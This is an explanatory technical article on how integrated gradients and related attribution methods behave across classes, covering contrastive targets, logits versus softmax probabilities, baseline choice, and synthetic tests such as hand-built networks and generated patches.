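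A difference between two contrastive maps can be misleading. For any linear attribution method, the map of $B - A$ is the map of $A - B$ with the signs reversed. If the logit maps for $A$ and $B$ differ only by numerical noise, the contrastive map consists of that noise, and scaling it to full brightness makes it look meaningful. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a photograph of a zebra and an elephant for which layer-wise relevance propagation produces the same map for both animals, while a contrastive version of the method separates them clearly. But the paper also warns that contrastive maps always differ between classes and are not necessarily meaningful for every class.

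*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) contrasts the logits of the input with those of a reference input, in a method for microscope slides of tissue. The name can mislead because the method involves no second class.

### Attributions of probabilities

Softmax probabilities sum to one for every input. The sum of all the probabilities is therefore a constant function, whose gradient is zero, and linearity gives

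$$\sum_k \mathrm{IG}_i^{p_k}(x) = 0$$

for every variable $i$. If a pixel has a positive attribution for the probability of "fireboat", its attributions for the other 1,000 classes must add up to the same amount with a negative sign. This holds even with very few integration steps, since the gradients cancel at each point on the path. Logits have no such constraint. In the example, $x_3$ counts in favour of both.

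With only two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, so the two probability maps are negatives of each other. In the example, they are $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Both have absolute values $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so comparing absolute values would make these opposite maps look identical.

With more classes the result is only approximate. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with Grad-CAM and similar methods on bird photographs. When two species dominated the prediction, their probability maps were almost complementary, with one positive where the other was negative. Their logit maps looked much alike and differed mostly in intensity.

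Integrated gradients need not produce such complementary maps. Grad-CAM uses the gradient only at the photograph, where the two leading classes have nearly all the probability, so one can gain only if the other loses. The path of integrated gradients starts at the baseline, where both classes may be unlikely. For TensorFlow's fireboat photograph, the probabilities of "fireboat" and "pier" add up to about 0.45. If both are close to zero for a black image, completeness requires the attributions in the two maps to sum to about 0.45, whereas they would sum to zero if the maps were exact negatives.

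The gradient of a probability shows which comparison a probability map makes. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work it out with the chain rule. Rearranged slightly, the result for class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c(1 - p_c)\left[\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s \neq c} w_s \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad w_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_c}.$$

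The bracket is the slope of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of the slopes of all the other logits, with more weight on likelier classes. For the fireboat photograph, "pier" has a weight of about 0.19 and "suspension bridge" about 0.08. If a variable has the same slope in every logit, as $x_3$ does, the bracket is zero.

Wang and Wang call the bracket a weighted contrast. At a single point, the factor in front of it is the same for every pixel, so the gradient of the probability and the weighted contrast differ only in scale. The relation is looser for integrated gradients because both the factor and the weights change along the path. The competing classes with the most weight in a nearly black copy of the photograph may differ from those in the original. The factor is also close to zero wherever the probability is close to 0 or 1, so most of the attribution comes from the part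 of the path where the probability is between these extremes.

When integrated gradients is applied to a class's probability, the map for an unlikely class is faint. The model gives "suspension bridge" a probability of 5.7 per cent, so its attributions sum to at most 0.057. If a display scales each map to its own maximum, the "suspension bridge" map may look as strong as the one for "fireboat".

### Adding the same function to every logit

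The similarity between two logit maps can change without any change in the classifier's probabilities. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all the logits multiplies every $e^{z_k}$ by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same. But it also adds the gradient of $g$ to every logit's gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to argue that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own, since a suitable $g$ can give it any structure.

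The argument also applies to integrated gradients because the method is linear, so adding $g$ to every logit adds the attributions of $g$ to every logit map. In the three-variable example, the logit maps $(3, 1, 5)$ and $(1, 3, 5)$ have a correlation of 0.5. Adding $95x_3$ to both logits changes the maps to $(3, 1, 100)$ and $(1, 3, 100)$, which have a correlation of 0.999. Subtracting $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 5x_3$ from the original logits gives $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1, 0)$, which have a correlation of −1. All three networks assign the same probabilities to every input and have the same contrastive map, $(2, -2, 0)$.

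The similarity in the original network has a simple source. Any logit can be written as

$$z_k = \log p_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where the second term is the same for all classes. The attributions of that shared term are $(2, 2, 5)$ in the example, and those of $\log p_A$ and $\log p_B$ are $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1, 0)$. Each logit map is the shared map plus a small part specific to its class. If the shared term dominates in a trained image classifier too, the logit maps of all its classes will look alike, however different the reasons for choosing one class over another.

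*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses an image classifier to demonstrate the problem. The paper adds the same quantity, computed from a late layer, to every logit. This changes the heatmaps based on logits but not those based on probabilities.

This bears on implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with the same outputs must get the same attributions. Integrated gradients on logits violates this axiom if one regards the probabilities as the outputs, so Lerma and Lucas conclude that the method has to use probabilities. Someone who regards the logits as the outputs can reply that the altered networks are different functions and should be expected to produce different maps. Lerma and Lucas object that training compares the probabilities with the correct answers, which makes the logits an intermediate step. The usual training objective therefore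 doesn't fix the term shared by all the logits.

This doesn't prove that the shared term is arbitrary in networks people actually train. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look as sensible as they do because the logits also carry information about how typical an image is of each class, which the probabilities don't contain. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The ordinary version classified 78.0 per cent of the test images correctly. A version whose training strengthened the information about typical images reached 72.2 per cent, and one whose training weakened it reached 74.9 per cent.

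They then used each network's logit gradients to pick out the least relevant pixels, replaced these with the average colour, and measured how much accuracy remained. The gradients from the weakened version did worst, even when they were used to explain the ordinary network. So two networks of similar accuracy can have logit gradients of very different quality. But the networks' probabilities differ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the shared term. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid using logit gradients for interpretation where possible.

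Their appendix warns that gradients taken after the softmax are not safe either, because a tiny but very rapid ripple in the training loss barely changes the loss but can change its gradient enormously. Integrated gradients is less affected by this than the plain gradient. For a function of one variable, completeness limits the effect of a ripple of height $\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$, however rapid the ripple is.

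### Choosing a target

A class's logit is the right target for finding out what raised that class's score. The difference between two logits is the right target for finding out why the model favored one class over another. A probability is for comparing a class with all the others, and the most likely of those other classes count most. For a misclassified photograph, the difference between logits is usually the most useful target because the user already has two classes in mind.

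A contrast between more than two classes can be defined in several ways. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a variant of Grad-CAM, subtracts either the mean of the other logits or their log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. The mean suits cases where the other logits are similar, and the log-sum-exp suits cases where one is much larger than the rest. Wang and Wang found that subtracting the mean barely changed Grad-CAM maps for 200 bird species, because the likely alternatives have little weight in an average over 199 classes. Subtracting only the largest other logit makes the maps of the top two classes exact negatives of each other and ignores the third class.

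Up to a constant, the log-sum-exp contrast is the logarithm of the odds of the class, $p_c/(1 - p_c)$. Its gradient is the bracket in the formula above without the factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$. Integrated gradients therefore makes the same comparison for this target as for the probability, but does not give less weight to the parts of the path where $p_c$ is close to 0 or 1.

A logit map can fail to show which regions lower a class's probability. For a photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network gives 73.1 per cent to "northern fulmar" and 22.1 per cent to the correct species. Wang and Wang blur the regions that count against "albatross" in its Grad-CAM map, which should raise its probability. The probability instead falls below 5 per cent when the map's target is the logit, but rises to 83.5 per cent when the target is the weighted contrast.

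The pattern holds across many bird photographs. The researchers keep only the regions that a Grad-CAM map marks as positive, or only those it marks as negative, and blur the rest. The table shows the average probability of the second most likely species after blurring, as a share of the top two species' combined probability.

| | Before | Positive regions, logit | Positive regions, weighted | Negative regions, logit | Negative regions, weighted |
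|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 29.0% | 40.6% | 77.6% | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 28.8% | 46.1% | 75.9% | 40.2% | 19.9% |

With logit maps, keeping only the regions that supposedly count against a species raises its share instead of lowering it. This is probably because a region can lower the second species' logit while lowering its main rival's even more. Eriksson and colleagues obtained similar numbers with their own code, though their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones. Both groups included only images on which the second species had a probability above 10 per cent, and neither ran this test on integrated gradients.

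However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that methods that integrate gradients do better when they explain logits, and that logits lead to better localization. Wang and Wang also conclude that logits are better for locating objects and probabilities are better for contrasting classes. The better choice depends on the purpose because evidence that several classes share helps a method mark a whole object but does not help it tell two classes apart.

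Many papers don't state whether they explain the logit or the probability, as the benchmark paper also notes. Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability. But Wang and Wang point out that image classifiers in PyTorch usually come without the softmax, so people who use Captum often explain logits without choosing to. Two studies that both report "integrated gradients for class $k$" may therefore have explained different functions.

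### Labels that are not rivals

In a network with a separate yes/no prediction for each label, each probability comes from its own logit through the sigmoid function, $p_k = 1/(1 + e^{-z_k})$. The gradient of $p_k$ is $p_k(1 - p_k)$ times the gradient of $z_k$ and doesn't depend on the other logits, so an input feature's attributions need not sum to zero across labels.

If $A$ and $B$ in the three-variable example were labels of this kind, each logit would rise from 0 to 9 along the path and each probability from 0.5 to almost 1. The attributions would be about $(0.17, 0.06, 0.28)$ for $A$ and $(0.06, 0.17, 0.28)$ for $B$. The shared feature $x_3$ again has the largest attribution in both maps, even though the targets are probabilities. This is appropriate because $x_3$ makes both labels more likely and the labels aren't mutually exclusive. The argument about shifting logits doesn't apply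 here, because adding the same function to both logits would change both probabilities.

A single sigmoid output still contrasts the label with its absence. Wang and Wang prove that, for a linear model with two classes, training with one sigmoid output is equivalent to training with two softmax outputs and taking the difference of their logits. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the logit of a network with one sigmoid output, so it explains "yes" against "no" without defining a contrastive target.

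In the *RISE* example with the labels "bird" and "person", the map for "bird" therefore explains the distinction between bird and no bird. A user could subtract one logit from the other to compare bird with person, but the network itself does not make that comparison.

### One next word against another

The choice of target matters even more in language models, because so many tokens (words or word fragments) could come next. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicts "barking". An ordinary explanation of "barking" usually gives the most weight to the last word, "from". This is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would support "crying" and "walking" just as well. When they explain why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying", the important word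 is "dog", and when the alternative is "walking", it is "stop".

"From" corresponds to $x_3$ here. It raises the scores of all the plausible continuations, and its contribution cancels in the difference between two of them. Yin and Neubig use the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and the effect of erasing a word. They do not test integrated gradients, but its linearity guarantees the same cancellation if the word contributes equally to both scores.

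Grammar can be used to test contrastive explanations, which explain why a model predicted one word rather than another. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the evidence for "herself" over "himself" should be "Katherine". Across twelve such patterns, contrastive explanations of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generally ranked the relevant word higher than ordinary explanations, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction.

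In another test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, and explanations raised this only slightly. When the explanation multiplied the gradient by the input, they were right 64.0 per cent of the time with the ordinary version and 65.6 per cent with the contrastive version. With erasure, the figures were 63.1 and 64.6 per cent. On the examples where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students did little better than chance even with contrastive explanations, at 52.3 per cent.

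Yin and Neubig tested more directly whether maps change with the output. They fixed one predicted word, explained it against each of 10,000 alternatives, and grouped the alternatives whose explanations were similar. With "he" as the prediction, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". With a singular noun, plural nouns formed groups. The explanations therefore changed systematically with the alternative and stayed similar where the grammatical reason was the same.

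On text, integrated gradients needs an extra step to produce one score per token. A model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the method gives an attribution to each number. Adding these attributions yields a signed score for the token. Treating them as a vector and taking its length yields a score that can't be negative, so with a contrastive target, the explanation of "barking" against "crying" is identical to that of "crying" against "barking". *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the vector length when it applies integrated gradients to the logit of a chosen next word, such as "liberal" or "conservative". It reports that the method performs poorly on large language models and links this to intermediate inputs unlike those the models normally receive.

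*GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) keeps the signs of the attribution scores. It explains the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one, such as a truthful answer and a false one. If each response were a single token, this would equal the difference between their logits, because the shared term in the log-probabilities cancels. A positive score means that a prompt token favours the preferred response, and a negative score means that it favours the other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, removing the most negative tokens shifted two language models further towards the preferred response, and removing the most positive ones had the opposite effect.

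This is direct evidence that the signs of a contrastive integrated-gradients map can match a model's behaviour, but it covers only the few strongest tokens. The main experiments also use only five integration steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Nguyen and colleagues use the scores to steer the models towards better answers, and find that a single response also works as the target when no pair is available.

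Other recent work still explains one output at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a single output logit. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explains the word that came next in a story, using the word's logit for integrated gradients and its softmax probability for erasure. Any difference between the two methods' results could come partly from this difference in target. If the word consists of several tokens, the study normally explains only the first, so two words that begin with the same token would get the same map.

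Researchers also need to keep the target fixed while they compare maps. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in a text over many steps. By default, the paper's method uses the text produced so far as the target. That text can change between steps, so a change in the map may reflect a change in the target. The method also offers a fixed text as the target.

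Contrastive targets raise the same issue if the rival is defined as "the highest-scoring other word", because that word may change partway through a calculation. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which uses interventions instead of integrated gradients, avoids this by choosing both the answer token and its strongest rival before intervening. The equivalent for integrated gradients would be to choose the rival at the actual input and keep it along the whole path. Otherwise the map could mix evidence against "pier" from the dark copies of a photograph with evidence against "suspension bridge" from the bright ones.

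## How the baseline affects the maps of different classes

The comparisons between classes so far have used one baseline, usually a black image or all zeros. This baseline can favour one class over another. By completeness, the attributions for a class sum to its score at the input minus its score at the baseline, so the total attributed to the pixels depends on the class.

Take two logits with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$:

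$$A = 2.0 + 1.5x_1 - 1.4x_2, \qquad B = 1.5x_1 + 0.6x_2.$$

| Class | Score at baseline | Score at input | Total | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| $B$ | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The classes end with the same score, but $A$'s score rises by only 0.1 from the baseline, so its two large attributions nearly cancel. If a program scales each map to its own largest value, $A$ gets $(1, -0.93)$ and $B$ gets $(1, 0.4)$, so the map for $A$ looks at least as strong as the map for $B$. If the program also drops the signs, $A$ appears to have two strong features in its favour. Most of $A$'s score was already present at the baseline and is not attributed to either feature. Printing the baseline and final scores next to each map would show this.

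The baseline also affects the contrastive map. The attributions for $A - B$ are $(0, -2)$, which looks like strong evidence against $A$, although the two classes tie at the input. The map is correct, because $A$'s score was 2 higher than $B$'s at the baseline and the change in $x_2$ removed that lead.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the score itself and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline. In a two-class softmax network, a baseline can meet this condition for one class but not both, because the two probabilities sum to one. With 1,001 classes, all the probabilities can be small at once. For logits, a score of zero has no special meaning, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Someone comparing two logit maps should check instead whether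 the two classes have equal logits at the baseline.

### Pixels that match the baseline

The shared factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline, whichever class is being explained. With a black baseline, no map can mark a black object, even if the network recognises it.

Suppose a network recognises a black cat by its contrast with a bright sofa, so that the cat logit is $s - c$, where $s$ is the brightness of the sofa and $c$ that of the cat. The photograph has $s = 1$ and $c = 0$, which gives a score of 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the sofa if the baseline is black, and to the cat if the baseline is white, since $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$. Both maps satisfy completeness, and both are reasonable, because the silhouette appears on a black picture when the sofa brightens and on a white picture when the cat darkens.

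If a white dog is on the sofa with the black cat and the baseline is black, the dog map can mark the dog's body, but the cat map can't mark the cat's. A researcher who checks whether each map marks the right animal would conclude that the method works for dogs and fails for cats. With a white baseline, they would conclude the opposite. If both animals and the baseline were black, neither map could mark its own animal, however different the two gradients were. Subtracting one map from the other wouldn't help, because the difference would also be zero on the animals' bodies.

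The baseline also limits which colour values within a single pixel can get credit. A pure red pixel has the values (255, 0, 0), so with a black baseline only its red value can get any. If the network distinguishes red from white by the absence of green and blue, the map cannot show this.

Similarly, for their translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline that sets every token's embedding to zero, except for the sentence's start and end markers. Those markers therefore get zero attribution for every word of the translation, whatever the network does with them.

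### A network that counts colours

Nobody knows exactly which pixels matter to a trained network, so it is hard to tell how much a poor baseline distorts its maps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand. They had found that designing the data alone is not enough. They trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it classified both correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but did no better than chance on the central ones, so it had ignored half of the features built into the data.

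Their main hand-built network finds which of four patch colours is most common in an image. Each image has a dark grey background with the colour values (20, 20, 20) and four patches, each with its own colour. About half the pixels in a patch have the patch's colour and the rest match the background. The network detects and counts the pixels of each patch colour, uses the counts as logits and turns them into probabilities with a softmax.

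Because a higher probability for one colour means a lower probability for the others, a pixel of the winning colour counts for the target and a pixel of any other patch colour counts against it. Suppose a smaller version has only two colours, the image has three red pixels and one blue one, and each pixel's contribution to its count grows steadily along the path. The probability of "red" rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Each red pixel should get about 0.19 and the blue pixel about −0.19, and these four attributions sum to the rise of 0.38. The attributions for "blue" have the opposite signs.

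Zhang and colleagues give pixels of the winning colour a true value of 1, pixels of the other patch colours −1, and background pixels 0. After scaling each map to lie between −1 and 1, they compare its attributions $a_j$ with the true values $g_j$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

Precision falls when the map marks irrelevant pixels, and recall falls when it marks relevant ones too weakly. The F1 score combines the two. The researchers calculate these measures for the positive features, for the negative features, and for both together, ignoring sign.

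Integrated gradients becomes significantly more precise when the researchers replace the usual black baseline, (0, 0, 0), with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), even though the two colours look almost the same to a person. With the black baseline, the background gets positive and negative attributions more or less at random. The paper shows the scores, including those for positive and negative features, in charts without listing the numbers.

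A black baseline causes two problems here. First, every background pixel differs from the baseline by 20, so it can receive an attribution. Second, black is neither one of the four target colours nor the background colour. Zhang and colleagues deliberately added channels that respond to any such colour, and connected them at random to the part of the network that counts pixels, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. The imitation is plausible, but they chose how erratic to make it, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size in a trained classifier.

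Some of the improvement with the correct baseline is also automatic. Every background pixel equals the baseline, so its attribution must be zero, and every other pixel is relevant. The precision without signs is therefore exactly 1 whatever the network computes, unless the whole map is zero. A method that ignored the network and returned each pixel's difference from the baseline would also score 1. The scores for positive and negative features are better evidence about class sensitivity because they depend on whether the map separates the winning colour from its rivals.

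A simpler network in the same paper counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30. Black is the true baseline here, and integrated gradients identifies the white pixels almost perfectly. This suggests that the baseline caused much of the trouble in the colour task, although black pixels again get zero attribution automatically and there are no competing classes to confuse.

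The colour task gives reason to doubt that a baseline can be chosen with the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the score falls. Integrated gradients ranks first of eight methods on this test and on the insertion test, which adds pixels back, but seventh by its F1 score on the positive features. Across the eight methods, the ranking by F1 score has a correlation of only 0.02 with the insertion ranking and 0.47 with the deletion ranking. Both tests fill the missing pixels with (0, 0, 0), which triggers the network's erratic behaviour.

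Zhang and colleagues say that their test can only rule methods out, because a method that does well on one network may do badly on another. The test also covers only the winning colour in each image, so it does not check whether the signs reverse when a losing colour becomes the target. An ordinary photograph has no background colour that the network was built to ignore, so it has no obvious equivalent of (20, 20, 20). The researchers suggest looking for a suitable baseline for each image, perhaps with a generative model.

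### Noise, blur and averages

With a random-noise baseline, there is no single colour that the method misses. Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise as another way to represent the absence of objects, but note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Noise needs no extra computation. By chance, however, some pixels will be close to their baseline values and get small attributions for every class. Two class maps made with the same noise image share this speckle, which makes them look more alike. If each class has its own noise image, the speckle differs, so part of the difference between the maps has nothing to do with the classes. Changing the baseline may also leave much of the graininess. *Guided Integrated Gradients* lists the baseline as one proposed cause of noisy maps, but its own experiments trace some of the noise to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight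 path.

Another option is to set each baseline pixel to black or white, whichever is further from that pixel's value in the photograph. No pixel can then match the baseline. But the baseline becomes a harsh negative of the photograph, with the outlines of objects still visible, so it represents absence poorly.

A blurred copy of the photograph is a baseline closer to the original, and the total for each class is the difference in its logit between the two images. If the husky logit is 5 for the blurred copy and 8 for the sharp one, while the shih-tzu logit goes from 5 to 6, the totals are 3 and 1. The general shape of a dog survives the blurring, so it drops out of both maps and leaves finer details such as fur texture. This could make the maps of two breeds differ more. For a dog and a cat, whose blurred shapes may already differ, it could remove some of the evidence that separates them.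 The inside of an evenly coloured object barely changes when blurred, so it still gets almost no attribution for any class.

Averaging integrated gradients over many baselines deals with the blind spot more directly. In the cat example, averaging the results from the black and white baselines gives 0.5 to the cat and 0.5 to the sofa. The baselines are often random training images, an approach called expected gradients. The attributions for a class then add up to its score at the input minus its average score over those images. If 1,000 classes are equally common and the network's average probabilities match their frequencies, every class has about the same average score, 0.001.

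Averaging over baselines still leaves a blind spot. For a linear function with coefficient $w_i$, the averaged attribution is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}'_i)$, where $\bar{x}'_i$ is the pixel's mean value over the baselines, so a pixel equal to this mean gets zero for every class. This matters less than a blind spot at black, because large objects seldom match the mean at every pixel. In a nonlinear network, even a pixel at the mean can get a nonzero attribution, because the contributions from different baselines need not cancel.

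The main drawback is the added computation. With 50 baselines and 100 steps for each, a map takes 5,000 gradients instead of 100, and every further class takes another 5,000. Taking a single random point on each path requires less computation, but the estimates are noisier and the attributions take longer to approach their correct total. The intermediate inputs are also blends of two unrelated photographs, which are hardly more natural than a darkened photograph. Two classes should share the same baselines and random points, so that their contrastive map is still the difference between their individual maps and some of the sampling error cancels.

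### Starting from an image of another class

The baselines above are meant to represent no class in particular. Another option is to use an image that the network assigns to a rival class as the baseline, so that the map contrasts the input with an example of that class.

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, do this with adversarial examples, images that someone has altered slightly to change the network's prediction. To explain why the network chose class $t$ over class $i$, their method starts at the photograph and repeatedly changes every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the probability of $i$. It stops when the network predicts $i$ or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. The attribution of pixel $j$ is

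$$-\sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_j}\, d_j, \qquad d_j = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. A pixel gets a positive attribution if moving it towards $i$ makes $t$ less likely. The minus sign is there because the search moves away from the photograph, whereas the attribution describes the return journey. With small enough steps, the attributions sum to the probability of $t$ at the photograph minus its probability at the adversarial example.

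This removes two obstacles to class sensitivity. A black pixel can receive attribution because the search can brighten it. Each change is also the same size for bright and dark pixels, so the map isn't multiplied by a copy of the photograph.

The signs of these attributions need careful interpretation, though. In the earlier network with two classes and three variables, $A - B = 2x_1 - 2x_2$. For an input near $(1,1,1)$ at which $A$ is slightly ahead, the search towards $B$ lowers $x_1$, raises $x_2$ and leaves $x_3$ alone. The shared feature $x_3$ correctly gets zero, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ get equal positive attributions, whereas integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives them opposite signs. The attribution to $x_2$ is positive here because a higher $x_2$ would favour $B$. With two softmax classes, no attribution can be negative, because the two probabilities always change in opposite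 directions.

The method also gives zero for every attribution when the rival $i$ is the class that the network already predicts, because the search stops before its first step. For TensorFlow's fireboat photograph, one can therefore use it to ask why the network predicted "fireboat" rather than "pier", but not what in the image favoured "pier" over "fireboat".

Pan and colleagues add up the maps for many rival classes to explain the prediction as a whole. They justify this by the rule that the gradients of all the class probabilities sum to zero. That holds at any single point, but the searches for different rivals follow different paths, so they have to assume that the sum of the maps is equivalent to an ordinary explanation. On ImageNet they sample 20 of the 999 rivals to save time, so a close competitor such as "pier" has only a 2 per cent chance of being included. Each step needs two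 gradients, one for each class, so 20 searches of 15 steps would take 600 gradients. Their displays also raise the lowest 80 per cent of attributions to a common floor, which hides most of any negative evidence.

Other methods keep the straight line and change only the starting point. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes boundary-based integrated gradients, which starts from the closest adversarial example. There is a good argument for pairing such a baseline with a contrastive target. At the boundary between "fireboat" and "pier", the two logits are equal, so the attributions of their difference sum to the full logit difference for the photograph, which is about 0.94 given the probabilities of 32.6 and 12.7 per cent. With a black baseline, the total would also depend on the difference between the two logits for a black image.

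Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples make good baselines. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) argues that they remove the ambiguity of choosing a baseline because the network determines them, and Pan and colleagues make a similar case. But someone still has to choose the rival class and the size of the permitted change. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against such baselines in 2017. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" and so pass their check that the baseline's score is near zero, but it still contains a microscope, and traces of it may appear in the elephant map. They want a baseline without any signal, so that whatever appears in the map comes from the input. Their objection is weaker when the map is meant to show what separates two particular classes, because the baseline is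 then supposed to represent the rival class. Even then, the tiny changes in an adversarial example may not correspond to any feature a person would recognise.

A generative model can make more recognisable changes. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes MedXGAN, which edits the image into a plausible one with a classifier score near zero. For a medical scan, this might be the same scan without the signs of disease. MedXGAN then interpolates within the generative model's internal representation to keep the intermediate images plausible. The method requires training the generative model together with the classifier, and any pixel that the edit leaves unchanged still gets zero attribution. The published formula also multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its total change, which is correct only if the pixel changes at a constant rate. On a curved path, the attributions need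 not sum to the change in the score, so the usual check for numerical error no longer applies.

When the baseline depends on the class, the maps for two classes may differ because the targets differ or because the baselines do. Computing maps for both targets from each of the two baselines separates these effects but takes twice the computation.

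## The experiment with generated patches

Zhang and colleagues knew which pixels mattered to their colour-counting network because they had set its weights by hand. Khakzar and colleagues wanted similar control over an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, so they left the network unchanged and used it to generate small patches of pixels, each of which raises the score of a chosen class. When an image contains patches for two classes, a class-sensitive method should mark the patch for the class it is explaining. The researchers tested nine methods this way in 2022. Integrated gradients favoured the right patch but still placed a good deal of attribution on the wrong one.

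The researchers generate features because nobody knows which parts of a natural photograph a network uses for each class. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels doesn't reliably identify those parts, since the score may fall only because the damaged image looks unnatural. *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (Khakzar, 2023) points out that retraining the network on damaged images avoids that problem but tests whether a network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used.

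### Making the patches

The researchers start with an image of random noise, which represents the absence of features. They choose a class and adjust the pixels inside a patch until the class's score is high, while keeping the network's weights and the rest of the image fixed. They move the patch around during this process so that its effect does not depend on its position. To remove a patch, they put the noise back.

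Adjusting the patch's pixels directly tends to get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers generate the patch with a second network and adjust that network's weights instead. This generator starts with random weights and turns a fixed random input into the patch's pixels. The technique comes from *Deep Image Prior* (2017), which found that the structure of an untrained convolutional network captures many regularities of natural images. Patches made this way look somewhat like the class they activate. The test doesn't require this resemblance, but it makes the maps easier to judge by eye.

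Each patch must also leave certain other scores unchanged. Write $F_B(a,b)$ for B's score when the noise image contains patches $a$ and $b$, $F_B(b)$ for its score with patch $b$ alone, and $F_B(\varnothing)$ for its score on pure noise. To stop patch $a$ from affecting B, the researchers add a penalty such as

$$\big(F_B(a,b) - F_B(b)\big)^2,$$

which is zero when removing patch $a$ makes no difference to B. The appendix of the paper passes $F$ through a softmax, so these scores must be logits. That is a sensible choice here, because a patch that raises A's logit will usually lower B's probability and could then hardly count as irrelevant to B.

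The optimization has to raise one score and hold another still, and these aims can conflict. To balance them, the researchers adapt a method from Guo, Haque and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Task Prioritization for Multitask Learning*, which gives more weight to whichever task is going badly. The weight of a penalty depends on

$$\tanh\left(\frac{|\text{change in score}|}{\text{smaller of the two scores, in absolute value}}\right).$$

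The value is about 0.20 if removing a patch lowers the score from 12 to 10, and 0.96 if it lowers the score from 30 to 10. The weight is a running average of these values, so it shrinks as the patch has less effect.

The optimization continues until the unwanted effects fall below a threshold. In the published version, Khakzar and colleagues report that removing a patch still changes scores that should stay constant, by an average of 7.1 per cent in the tests with two patches and 6.5 per cent in the test with one. These results are slightly weaker than the guarantee of no contribution that the researchers claim, but the unwanted effects are small compared with the attributions that several methods give to the wrong patch.

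One might object that a patch on a field of noise is as unnatural as a photograph with missing pixels. The researchers reply that an attribution method should identify the contributions to a function's output for any input, natural or not. This is a good reason to use patches for testing whether a method describes the network's behaviour correctly. It gives less reason to expect the same scores on photographs, which contain many overlapping features.

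### The three tests

In the double-feature test, patch $a$ should raise A without affecting B, and patch $b$ should raise B without affecting A. The researchers optimize both patches together:

$$\min_a\; L_A(a) + \big(F_B(a,b) - F_B(b)\big)^2, \qquad \min_b\; L_B(b) + \big(F_A(a,b) - F_A(a)\big)^2.$$

The term $L_A(a)$ is low when patch $a$ activates A. It can be simply $-F_A(a)$, or a loss that brings A's score to a fixed value. If $S^A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in the map for A, and $S^B_i$ its attribution in the map for B, the double-feature score is

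$$\frac{\sum_{i \in a \cup b} \min(S^A_i, S^B_i)}{\sum_{i \in a} S^A_i + \sum_{i \in b} S^B_i}.$$

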